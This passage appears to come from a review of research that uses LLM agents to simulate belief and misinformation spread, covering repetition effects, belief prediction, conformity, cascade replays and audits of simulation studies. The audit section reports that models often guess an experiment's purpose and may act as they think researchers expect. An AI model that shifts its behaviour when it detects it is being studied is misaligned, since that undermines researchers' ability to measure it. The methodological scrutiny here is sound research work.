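Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, moved the test to a simulated social network. The agent scrolled through five feeds of four posts each and could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The agent then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers used the same 100 statements, which are not available online, to reduce the chance that a model had been trained on them. They collected 336,000 ratings from four small models.

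| Change in average rating after repetition | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every scale, most of all for importance, which looks like a mere exposure effect. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change for truth or importance and rated repeated statements slightly less interesting. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect and recommend it as the closest match to people. But Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose considerably, unlike those of the people in the 2023 experiment. Llama's ratings rose only for truth, and by just a tenth of a point.

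The size of the effect is harder to compare. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments on people that found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. If the models had used all seven ratings equally often, the standard deviation would be 2 points, and a rise of one point would match the human effect. If their ratings varied less, a one-point rise would be a larger effect. Gemma and Qwen are therefore probably at least as sensitive as people, while Llama and GPT-5-nano are much less so.

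Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings most for the statements that initially seemed least true. At the higher temperature setting, the fitted line predicts a gain of about 1.6 points for a statement rated 2 when new, and about 0.1 for one rated 6. A simulation with Gemma would therefore especially favour an account that keeps posting an implausible claim. The same account would gain nothing from repetition if the agents ran on GPT-5-nano.

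The experiment does not show how the effect works in models. In studies of people, minutes or weeks pass between seeing a statement and rating it, whereas the model still has all five feeds in its prompt when it gives its rating. The prompt also contains the model's own comments on the repeated post, and it may be rating the statement to match them. Because the agents did not rate the posts they had seen only once, the results also do not show whether five exposures have more effect than one.

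Differences between feeds accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for only 6 per cent. Simulations that test repetition should therefore vary the surrounding posts as well as the model.

### Whether richer profiles help

If agents misjudge individuals because their profiles contain too little information, adding people's beliefs might help. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BELIEFSIM*, using two datasets of people judging whether claims were true. PANDORA has 318 participants and consists of rumours about news events, while MIST has 409 participants and 100 claims. A model scored a point for correctly predicting whether a particular participant had judged a claim true or false.

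The researchers compared a prompt that gave no information about the participant, one that gave a single demographic detail, such as age group or education, and others that added beliefs. "Observed" beliefs were the participant's own judgements of two other claims. "Imputed" beliefs were the most common answers of the participant's demographic group in the World Values Survey, an international survey on subjects such as religion, trust and morality.

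| Average accuracy | No profile | Group's beliefs and demographic detail |
|---|---|---|
| PANDORA | 56.8% | 65.6% |
| MIST | 88.9% | 90.9% |

Demographic details alone made predictions worse than no profile, while beliefs improved them. But the most successful prompts gave everyone in the same demographic group the same imputed beliefs, so they could improve the prediction for a typical member but could not account for disagreement among members. The participant's own judgements of other claims helped less than the group's beliefs, and combining the two was less accurate than using the group's beliefs alone.

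The gains are probably smaller than reported. Borah and colleagues divided the imputed beliefs into seven types, such as moral values and trust in sources of knowledge, and reported the type that gave the highest accuracy. Choosing the best of seven results makes some improvement likely by chance, especially for PANDORA, where 318 test cases leave an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points either way. A fair test would select the type of belief on one set of participants and measure accuracy on another.

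The high scores on MIST are also weak evidence that the models can simulate individuals, since a model given no information about the participants was already right 89 per cent of the time. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the profile did. Average accuracy on MIST ranged from 59 per cent for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to 96 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B.

Demographic details could also mislead the models. The team selected claims that two groups had judged the same way, then changed the participant's group in the prompt, for example from rural to urban. This change should not have affected the prediction, but the Llama and DeepSeek models often changed their answers, while Mistral and Qwen were more stable. This suggests that Llama and DeepSeek relied on stereotypes.

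A person's existing opinion on a subject helps a model predict their views much more than a general profile does. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models then predicted each person's final answer. With the person's initial answer in the prompt, five of the six showed no significant tendency to err in one direction. Without it, all six showed such a tendency, and adding details of demographics and personality made no consistent difference.

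These were matters of opinion, so the results may not carry over to false claims. They suggest that researchers should start a simulation with people's real views on the claim instead of using views the model generates. That solves the problem only for the first round, because agents start the second round with views that a model has predicted. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift" and warn that errors may accumulate as the population moves away from realistic starting points.

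### Changing their minds

A simulation of how beliefs spread has to reproduce how people react to each other. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to repeat an experiment in which people rated statements on immigration or on oil and fuel, saw what others thought, revised their ratings and chose whom to follow. Two thirds of the statements were false. They created a "digital twin" of each of 341 participants from demographic details and a short personality test, and showed it the same opinions the participant had seen. Each participant completed three rounds, which gave 1,023 comparisons for each of 12 open models.

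The twins' initial ratings matched the participants' poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.31. Some models did better than that on belief in the Korean survey, but their profiles also included attitudes, media habits and personal networks.

The twins then followed their peers more closely than people did. The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far someone's first rating was from their peers' average and how much they then moved towards that average. This correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. It reached 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. These models were oversensitive to what their peers said, whereas the survey models ignored a description of someone's friends. In a simulated network, such agents would converge on a common view too quickly, whether it is true or false.

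Pohl and colleagues found that people usually kept their original view after reading the comments, but when they changed it, the change was often large. The models changed their answers more often but by smaller amounts, and most of them chose the neutral position too often. A simulated population could therefore match the average change in belief but lack the few people who are suddenly won over by a claim and may be the most likely to pass it on.

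People also disagreed about which comment was the most convincing, while each model tended to prefer the same comments whichever participant it simulated. Costabile and colleagues saw the same uniformity when their agents checked facts, so in a simulation, an argument that persuades one agent is likely to persuade most of them.

The twins matched people better when choosing whom to follow. The average belief of the accounts they chose correlated strongly with the average belief of the accounts that people chose. However, both had to choose from the same short list, and even random choices from that list would have produced some correlation. Proma and colleagues also report that twins chose accounts further from their own views than people did. This happened with seven of the nine models tested on this task, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The network that such agents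 build may therefore have weaker echo chambers than a human one.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are not consistently closer to people. GPT-3 reproduced the human pattern in the 2023 repetition experiment, while GPT-5-nano did not, although it was tested in a different setting. In the survey study, GPT-5.1 predicted Korean respondents' beliefs better than GPT-4.1-mini (a correlation of 0.43 against at most 0.13), but the two models did about equally well on the two American surveys.

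Pohl and colleagues make the most direct comparison. The table shows the average distance between predicted and real final opinions, on a five-point scale.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 |

Llama 3.3, an older model, did worst, but the ranking does not follow size or general ability. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, did much better than GPT-5.2, and the fairly small Qwen3 32B did about as well as GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini had the second-largest error of the six but the smallest average bias, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. It would have looked like the best choice if the simulation had been validated only on average opinion.

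Greater ability may even make a model worse at simulating people. In the digital twin experiment, the models that reason before they answer gave the statements an average initial rating of 1.45 out of 4, compared with 2.25 for people and 2.55 for the other models. Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models were better at recognising false statements. That is useful in an assistant, but it makes a model less suitable for playing someone who believes the statement. Reasoning models also appeared less conformist on average than the others (0.37 against 0.47), but most of that difference came from Qwen3 4B, which did not conform at all. Without it, their average would be 0.45.

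Training on people's answers may work better than waiting for more capable models. In a second experiment, Borah and colleagues first trained a small addition to each model to predict how demographic groups answer the World Values Survey, then trained another to predict individual judgements of claims. On a later MIST study with different participants, Qwen 2.5 14B reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.0 per cent after ordinary single-stage training. Changing the demographic group in the prompt also no longer affected predictions where it should make no difference. The later study used a standard set of claims chosen for their reliability, which may have made the task easier. The method also predicts only belief, so correcting the link between belief and sharing would require training on data about both.

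## Simulated spread compared with records of real platforms

Errors in simulating individual users can cancel out, so a simulation could be inaccurate about most users and still predict the overall spread of a claim correctly. The errors could also grow, because each agent's reaction changes what the others see. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review this kind of simulation in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and separate studies that try to reproduce individual behaviour from those that try to reproduce group outcomes, such as the path of information through a network. To test whether a simulation reproduces a group outcome, researchers need a record of what happened on a real platform.

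### A replay of 198 Twitter rumours

Yang and colleagues used OASIS to replay 198 rumours from Twitter15 and Twitter16, two public datasets made for rumour detection. Each case involves 100 to 700 users, and the datasets record who reposted the rumour and when. The team collected the profiles and follow links of the users in each repost tree, along with some of their posts from the three days before the rumour began. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned this material into personas, and Llama 3 8B played the users. The agents could like, repost, follow or do nothing. Each simulation lasted 50 steps of three minutes, and the team compared it with the first 150 minutes of the real cascade.

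The simulated feed ranks posts from strangers by a score:

Score = R × F × S

R measures how new the post is, F how many followers its author has, and S how closely its text resembles the reader's profile and recent posts. The first two are

R = ln((271.8 − age)/100)

F = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1))

R is 1 for a new post. The paper does not give the unit of age, but if it is minutes, R falls to about 0.2 by the end of the 150 minutes. F is 1 for any author with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2 for an author with a million, so a celebrity's post ranks the same as an unknown user's post that is twice as similar to the reader's interests.

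The simulation also uses real data to set when agents act. An agent's chance of being active in a given hour is the number of times the real user was active in that hour, divided by the figure for the most active user in the group. The most active user therefore acts at all 20 steps of the hour, even if the real person posted only twice. In a test on 28 of the rumours, the team made every agent active at every step, and the simulation matched the real cascades much less well. Part of the match in speed therefore comes from the users' recorded habits rather than the language model's decisions.

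### How close the replay came

The team measured the size, depth and maximum breadth of each cascade minute by minute. For each measure, the error is the root mean square of the gap between the simulated and real curves, divided by the real curve's final value. The average error was about 30 per cent. For a cascade that ends with 300 users, an error of 30 per cent in size means a typical gap of 90 users.

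That is a loose fit, because if a real cascade grew at a steady rate, a flat line at half its final size would have an error of 29 per cent. The flat line has the advantage of using the final size, but it doesn't simulate any agents. Yang and colleagues do not compare OASIS with a baseline like this or with the independent cascade model.

The paper shows separate results for size, depth and breadth only as curves. On average across all 198 rumours, the simulated cascades were too shallow but showed no clear bias in size or breadth. Yang and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the simplified feed and the limited user profiles, which represent famous accounts better than the ordinary users who pass a post along. Without the recommendation system, most rumours stopped after one popular account had broadcast them. Some of the gap in depth may also come from how researchers reconstructed the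 real cascades.

The averages hide errors in individual cases, because a rumour that spreads too far in the simulation can offset one that spreads too little. The results also depend on chance. When the team simulated two of the rumours ten times each, the runs agreed well for the rumour with no competing posts. For the other, which had 33 other posts in circulation, only six of the ten runs stayed fairly close together.

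A more serious problem is that the agents represent people in the real repost tree, and the paper mentions no agents for the much larger number who saw the rumour and ignored it. The simulated cascade therefore can't grow beyond the people who really spread the rumour. Few Twitter users share any given post, so the hardest thing to predict is which ones will, and the replay includes that information from the start. It tests the timing and routes of reposting among known sharers, but it can't show whether OASIS would have predicted that the rumour would spread at all.

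Llama 3 may also have been trained on some of the stories. Twitter15 and Twitter16 had been public for years when the model was released in 2024, and Yang and colleagues do not discuss whether its training data included them. A model of this size probably did not memorise the times of individual reposts, but it could have learned that a rumour was famous or false, which might affect whether an agent shares it.

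### True and fabricated news

Yang and colleagues compare true rumours with false ones in a simulation separate from the replay, with 196 popular accounts and a million ordinary ones. They took four news stories, on health, technology, entertainment and education, and wrote a false counterpart to each. The same popular account posted both versions. Over 60 steps, the agents wrote 733,824 posts, and on all four topics more of these resembled the false story than the true one.

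This looks like the pattern that Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter, but the true and false posts differed in more than accuracy. All four false posts had hashtags, such as #EducationCrisis, and none of the true ones did. The false posts were also more dramatic. One announced that Amazon would eliminate its delivery drivers within two years, while its true counterpart described an expansion of drone deliveries. The labels are also doubtful, because the "true" entertainment story reports record takings for *Avengers: Forever*, and Marvel had released no film of that name.

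Another problem is that the team treated a post as related to a story if the two shared enough distinctive words, so posts that repeated a hashtag or called the story nonsense would tend to count. In MOSAIC, false posts got fewer shares than true ones, but neither simulation matched the true and false stories for both subject and style, so neither can be used to tell whether LLM agents favour false stories.

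### Herding

OASIS did less well when compared with a controlled experiment on people. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave comments on a website a random first vote to see whether later readers would follow it. Yang and colleagues repeated the design with 3,600 agents and 116,932 real Reddit comments, each of which started with one like, one dislike or neither.

Comments that started with a like ended with similar scores among agents and people. Comments that started with a dislike ended with much lower scores among agents, who tended to add dislikes or withhold likes, while people tended to offset the first vote. In a simulation of misinformation, this difference would give early critics too much influence, and one dislike might keep a false post's score low when human readers would have raised it.

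The team then tried false statements, such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta". With 100 agents, the initial vote made no visible difference. With 10,000 agents, those who commented on posts with an initial dislike rejected the statements more strongly than those who commented on the other posts. Yang and colleagues conclude that herding grows with the size of the group.

But the number of posts grew with the number of agents. At each step, about a tenth of the agents read five posts each, from a pool of 50 posts in the small simulation and 5,000 in the large one. Each post was therefore read about once per step in both simulations, so agents in the large one did not see posts with a larger audience. The large simulation did produce far more data, with about 1,393 new comments per step instead of 14. The effect may have been present with 100 agents but too small to detect. However, the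 paper also reports that disagreement rose overall, which a larger sample would not explain.

### Thirty simulated months on a technology forum

Most of these simulations are run only a few times, so it is hard to tell a real mismatch from chance. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) addressed this by simulating 30 days of the Voat forum v/technology 30 times and comparing the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. Voat was a site similar to Reddit with a strongly right-wing user base.

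The agents used Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safety training, because ordinary models tend to be too polite to imitate users of a hostile forum. Each agent had a persona with a right-wing leaning, a few technological interests and a level of toxicity. The agents had no memory, and they saw at most three earlier messages when they opened a thread. They could share links from a list of 1,000 that real users had posted.

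| Measure over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Threads started | 593 | 569 |
| Different users | 610 | 591 |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Messages per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Average toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Threads started by the most active 1% | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Connections held by the best-connected 1% | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| Pairs of users who interacted repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% |

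Tomašević and colleagues count the first three rows as matches because the 99 per cent confidence intervals overlap. They describe this as agreement on a coarse scale, which is right because 99 per cent intervals are wide. The published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference in daily active users, so it would count as a mismatch under the more common 5 per cent rule. The team had also set the agents' rates of arrival, departure and posting using other periods from the same forum, so the total number of users was partly an input.

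Like Voat's network, the simulated one had a well-connected core and a sparse periphery, but its core contained 19.6 per cent of the largest connected group of users, compared with 5.1 per cent on Voat. The simulation lacked the few very active people who dominated the real forum. Tomašević and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of activity they allowed and to the agents' lack of memory, which makes relationships harder to keep up.

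On average, simulated posts and comments were about 20 per cent more toxic than real ones. Opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic, while comments were about 15 per cent less toxic. In shorter test runs, neutral personas nearly halved the toxicity, which suggests that much of it came from the prompts.

The text seems to match best. Of the topics in the simulation, 99.6 per cent resembled at least one topic on Voat. However, the agents' interests and links already pointed them to those subjects. The test also doesn't measure how many of Voat's topics appeared in the simulation, so a simulation that discussed only Linux could score 100 per cent. The simulation produced about 24 topics per run, compared with 140 from a sample of Voat threads.

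### Why ordinary activity is a weak test

Nobody planted or tracked a false claim in the Voat simulation. Even if the simulation matched Voat's daily activity perfectly, that would reveal little about how false claims spread, because they usually make up a small part of what people post.

Suppose that 1,000 posts each reach 20 readers and 10 of the posts are false. Agents share true posts with probability 0.04. In one simulation they share false posts half as often. In another they share false posts 70 per cent more often, which is the difference Vosoughi and colleagues found.

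| Invented example | Agents avoid false posts | Agents favour false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sharing a false post | 0.02 | 0.068 |
| First-round shares of all posts | 796 | about 806 |
| Reproduction number of a false post | 0.4 | 1.36 |

The two simulations differ by about 1 per cent in total shares, far too little to notice against the natural variation in a forum. On Voat, the confidence interval for the average number of threads extended 13 per cent either side of the average. But false claims die out in one simulation and can spread through the whole network in the other, so researchers have to measure the sharing of false posts separately to tell the two simulations apart.

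A simulated network can also have roughly the right average number of connections and still lack most of the routes that produce a large outbreak. Users had 2.72 connections on average in the simulation and 2.31 on Voat. But spread depends more on the average number of onward routes, Σ k(k − 1)/Σ k, where k is each user's number of connections. If the best-connected 1 per cent all had the same number of connections, each would have about 47 on Voat and 20 in the simulation. These users would add 9.3 onward routes to the average on Voat and only 1.3 in the simulation. The connections are replies, not follow links, so these figures do not predict how a particular claim would spread.

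Conversely, a simulation could reproduce the spread of false claims but not toxicity or the number of comments. Researchers should validate the pattern they want to draw conclusions about, under conditions close to those of the experiment. A study of fact-checks, for example, needs data on how sharing changes after a correction, and neither the Twitter replay nor the Voat comparison includes any.

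### Imitating users of X

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested whether a model could write what particular X users wrote. They collected political posts and replies in English and German from the first half of 2023. They then had Llama 3.2 3B imitate politicians' posts on a given topic and ordinary users' replies to a given post. In one version, the prompt contained background on the politician or examples of the user's earlier replies. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned the model, training it further on such messages.

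They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the generated and real texts share. It is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical texts.

| BLEU score | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 |

Low scores are not surprising, since people can express the same opinion in many ways. But fine-tuning also brought the English replies closer to the real ones in meaning and sentiment. German replies remained poor. The team had collected 17.8 million English replies and only 185,000 German ones, and Llama had also seen much more English in its original training, so the experiment cannot show which shortage mattered more. English replies may have scored high partly because the researchers kept only the most active users, some of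 whom may repeat the same phrases.

Münker and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is often not enough, and that researchers should run a simulation in the setting where they fitted and checked it. Most of the experiments on false claims described earlier rely on prompting alone.

A separate classifier predicted whether a user would reply at all, which is more relevant to studies of spread. It was correct 97.8 per cent of the time in English and about 70 per cent in German. However, the test data contained equal numbers of replies and non-replies, whereas real users ignore nearly everything they see. If a user replied to one post in 1,000, a classifier that wrongly predicted a reply to 2.2 per cent of the other posts would predict about 23 replies instead of one. Very accurate predictions for individual posts could therefore still add up to a highly unrealistic cascade. The researchers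 also treated a missing reply as a decision not to reply, but many users may never have seen the post.

### Groups that try to agree on a hashtag

*Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (Jha, Priniski and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of LLM agents with groups of people. In an earlier experiment, people read a short account of the Fukushima nuclear disaster and then suggested hashtags for it over several rounds. They earned a reward when their hashtag matched that of a randomly chosen neighbour. The researchers gave the same task to networks of agents running on Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2 or Gemma.

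The study measured agreement by entropy, which is zero if everyone uses the same hashtag and rises as the group's choices become more varied. Entropy fell steadily in the human groups. It fell more slowly with Gemma and Qwen, hardly changed with Llama and rose with DeepSeek. People chose hashtags about causes and consequences, such as the earthquake or the displacement of residents, while the models nearly always named the general topic. Over successive rounds, most models' hashtags became less like the human ones.

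The prompt may partly explain why this result differs from the finding that agents in OASIS follow the herd too readily. It told the hashtag agents that they could reuse their previous answer, "but don't always do so", which works against agreement. The network may also have mattered. Jha and colleagues placed the agents in small-world networks, while their illustration of the human game shows a fully connected group. In an earlier game of the same type, fully connected groups agreed on a name, but groups in ring-shaped networks did not. Conformity in agents therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt, so researchers can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

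In a second test, the agents chose hashtags for the 2022 presidential election in the Philippines. No model produced strong agreement, and 10 to 50 per cent of the agents usually chose the most common hashtag in a round. The models favoured the first candidate on the list, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Jha and colleagues attribute this to his position in the prompt, but he also won the election, so the models' training data may have contained more about him than about his rivals. Changing the order of the names would distinguish between the two explanations.

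The real-world benchmark for this test was a collection of Twitter hashtags from January to May 2022. It shows which hashtags were common, so researchers can use it to test whether agents use similar language, but not whether hashtags spread between users as they did on Twitter. The researchers conclude that models can come close to human agreement on a simple, neutral story, but probably need more careful prompting for political ones.

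### Using simulated spread to detect fake news

A simulation could be useful without being realistic. *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AVOID, a system meant to detect false news before anyone has shared it. A small language model first classifies the article from its text. If its prediction is uncertain, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 simulate how the article would spread, and a second classifier uses both the article and the simulated network to predict whether the article is false.

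AVOID was more accurate than the best competing method on all three of its main datasets.

| Dataset | Best competitor | AVOID | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 92.6% | 96.0% | 3.4 |
| GossipCop | 86.4% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| Weibo | 91.8% | 93.6% | 1.8 |

The PolitiFact test set was a fifth of the 741 articles, so the gain there amounts to only about five articles. The gains on the two larger datasets are about 37 and 17 articles.

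Better detection does not show that the simulated spread is realistic, because a classifier can use any consistent difference between true and false stories. If false stories always died out in the simulation, the opposite of what happened on Twitter, the classifier would learn to label stories that die out as false.

AVOID also includes "verifier" agents, which use fact-checking tools to get information that ordinary users lack and warn others about false stories. A warning can stop a story from spreading, so the shape of the simulated network may reveal the fact-checker's verdict to the classifier. Accuracy fell when the team removed the verifiers. DeepSeek-V3 may also have seen the articles, or verdicts on them, during training. Giving the classifier only the verifiers' verdicts, with no simulated network, would test whether the simulated spread improves accuracy.

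Gu and colleagues accept that detection is only indirect evidence of realism, and they also compare their simulated cascades with real ones from Twitter. Their comparison uses a newer model than the one in OASIS.

| Average per cascade | PolitiFact: real | PolitiFact: simulated | GossipCop: real | GossipCop: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4.20 | 4.45 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| Structural virality | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.30 | 2.19 |
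| Connections per account | 1.88 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.64 |
| Verified users or verifier agents | 4.88 | 5.00 | 2.29 | 2.00 |

The figures are close, and unlike those in OASIS, the simulated cascades are not too shallow. But the researchers chose the number of verifiers in advance and limited the depth, so two of the four rows depend partly on these settings. The comparison also leaves out cascade size, the most important measure of spread, and does not separate true stories from false ones.

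The average cascade in Gu and colleagues' simulation looked much like a real one, but the simulation failed to reproduce the spread of one false and inflammatory story. This conspiracy story, about a coup led by Barack Obama, secret tunnels and a plot to kill Trump supporters, spread widely on Twitter, but only a handful of agents passed it on. Gu and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't share it because it was too implausible and because DeepSeek's safety training discouraged them from doing so.

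## Audits and reproductions of published simulations

In many of the experiments described so far, the researchers reported as a result something close to what they had prompted the agents to do. Other researchers have checked large numbers of published simulations for this and related problems. One team also reran several experiments without the suspect instructions, and another changed details of its own simulations that should not have affected the results.

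### An audit of 576 simulations

The largest audit is *The PIMMUR Principles*, named for the initials of six criteria. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers, and 31 of the studies deal with misinformation and the spread of information.

| Criterion | What a study needs | Misinformation studies that meet it | All studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents that differ in background, values, personality or role | 89.3% | 85.4% |
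| Interaction | agents whose output affects what other agents do | 100% | 92.6% |
| Memory | agents that act more than once and keep something from earlier rounds | 57.1% | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | prompts that don't push agents towards the expected result | 34.6% | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | prompts from which most models can't guess the purpose | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| Realism | a comparison with data on people | 69.0% | 36.1% |

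Of the 576 studies, 14 met all six criteria and 91.1 per cent clearly failed at least one. The percentages exclude studies that gave too little information to judge. The misinformation figures are consistent with 9 of 26 studies for minimal control and 8 of 26 for unawareness. The auditors treat all the rates as upper bounds because they suspect that studies with missing details often fail the criteria.

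Misinformation studies do unusually well on realism, perhaps because researchers can use public records of real cascades. But any direct comparison with data on people meets this criterion. The 30 simulated months of Voat would qualify, and so would a much looser comparison. The profile criterion is also easy to meet, since agents need to differ in only one kind of attribute.

Failing a criterion doesn't always make a study worse. For example, a telephone game in which each agent retells a story once fails the memory criterion. Baumann and Starnini's agents also had no memory, which is partly why their cascades were predictable. Misinformation studies most often fail the criteria of minimal control and unawareness. These failures are more serious because the prompt may have produced the result.

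### Prompts that lead the agents

To assess minimal control, the auditors gave six recent models the prompts and stated goal of each study, and asked whether anything in the prompts steered agents towards that goal. Instructions the simulation needed to run, such as telling agents to interact with their neighbours, were acceptable. An instruction to "act skeptical" counted as steering, because the simulation would run without it but might not produce the reported behaviour. A study failed if at least three models flagged its prompts.

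The models agreed only moderately with human judges. On 33 simulations from 20 papers, Cohen's kappa for the six models averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models also disagreed with each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted the prompts of 61.5 per cent of the misinformation studies, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted only 19.2 per cent.

According to the auditors, models often flagged personality traits that human experts consider a normal way to make agents differ. This would make the pass rate too low, while the missing prompts may make it too high, so the figure of 34.6 per cent is a rough estimate. Leading prompts are certainly common, though, and some are obvious without using a model to find them, such as Hu and colleagues' instruction that an agent "will easily accept any rumors".

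### Agents that recognise the experiment

People who work out what an experiment is testing may behave as they think the researcher expects. Language models could do the same, since their training data include descriptions of many classic social experiments. Even a prompt with no leading instructions can reveal an experiment's purpose if the experiment is famous enough.

The auditors tested this by giving each study's instructions to the same six models. They then told the models to forget the instructions, work out what the user intended, and name the social phenomenon under study. Three models judged the answers, and a correct answer had to name the phenomenon and describe how it works. Across all the studies, the models guessed correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. For misinformation studies the rate was 73 per cent, ranging from 58 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 88 per cent for Gemini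 3.7 Flash.

An earlier round with older models had a success rate of 50.8 per cent, and the auditors conclude that more capable models are less suitable for these experiments. But the earlier round covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the choice of studies. Giving old and new models the same prompts would settle whether it does.

The test also doesn't show that recognising a study's purpose changes a model's behaviour. A model may name the purpose when asked without this affecting how it plays a user. People might also guess the purpose of many of these studies, and the auditors did not test how often they would.

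The best evidence that agents behave differently when they recognise an experiment's purpose comes from a study of friendship. Groups of three agents repeatedly updated their opinions of each other, and some groups ended in a "balanced" state, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, 60.7 per cent of groups ended balanced, and agents frequently cited the theory of social balance in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer these relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent. But this change also removed information the agents needed to balance their relationships, so recognition may explain only part of the drop. A better test would give two sets of agents identical information and tell only one set the purpose.

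The auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie, whose training data stops at 1930. Such a model could not recognise a later experiment, but its training data would also contain nothing about social media or modern vaccines, so it would be a poor substitute for a person reading a rumour today.

### Fake news without the instruction to be biased

In *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, agents met at random and discussed a false claim. Their prompt said that people often show confirmation bias and told them to do the same, by favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs and being more sceptical of information that contradicted them. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran the experiment with and without this part of the prompt. Each run lasted 20 rounds and had 30 GPT-3.5 agents, two of which received the false claim at the start. The team ran each version 18 times,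 three times for each of six claims.

With the passage, an average of 56.11 per cent of agents believed the claim at the end, compared with 32.78 per cent without it. A single instruction therefore accounted for 23 percentage points, or about seven agents out of 30.

The reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives t(17) = 4.35 and P = 0.011, but this value of t with 17 degrees of freedom corresponds to a P of about 0.0004. The printed P-value fits a different test. The paper gives a spread of 32.16 points for one version and 18.17 for the other. If these are standard deviations over 18 runs, the standard error of the difference is

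√((32.16² + 18.17²)/18) = 8.7 points

and t is 23.33/8.7 = 2.68. With 34 degrees of freedom, P is then 0.011, as printed. So the P-value seems to come from a test that treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, which is also the test the paper says it used. The printed t has the degrees of freedom of a test that pairs each run with a run of the other version. The same mismatch appears in a second comparison with reworded prompts, where the difference was 16.1 points.

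The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level with either test, but the estimate is less precise than the paper suggests. The published 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 11.5 to 35.1 points, while the unpaired test would give about 6 to 41. Neither test accounts for the 18 runs using only six claims, so the effect could be quite different for other claims.

The auditors overstate the result when they say that the spread of belief "largely collapsed" without the instruction. The number of believers still rose from 2 to about 10 on average, compared with about 17 in the original version, so more than half of the growth remained. The result also varied by claim. Without the instruction, agents used basic geography to reject the story about hurricanes crossing the equator, and in nearly all runs every agent disbelieved it within five rounds.

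It is also unclear why the instruction increased belief. Most agents had not heard the claim at the start, and any agent inclined to doubt it should have become harder to convince. Confirmation bias could have kept agents who already believed the claim from changing their minds, or made it more attractive to agents whose other beliefs it suited. But the instruction also reminds the model that people are biased, which may have prompted it to act gullible. The auditors report that agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then endorsed the fake news. Replacing the instruction with a reminder that people make mistakes, with no mention of confirmation bias, would help separate these explanations.

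### A telephone game without the instruction to be accurate

The second reproduction was of a telephone game in which each of 15 agents passed a message to the next. The original prompt told agents to do this "in your own words as accurately as possible". The auditors compared it with a version that omitted "as accurately as possible" and one that asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible. They ran each version five times on each of 20 texts with GPT-3.5, producing 100 chains per version. Another model scored how similar in meaning each message was to the original text.

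Similarity fell faster without the instruction to be accurate, with an estimated effect of 0.011 (P < 0.0001). The paper's description of its statistical model suggests that this is the extra loss at each retelling. If so, the extra loss adds up to about 0.15 over 14 retellings, on a scale where 1 means an identical meaning. This moderate effect agrees with Mohamed and colleagues' finding that models preserved more facts when a prompt forbade changes.

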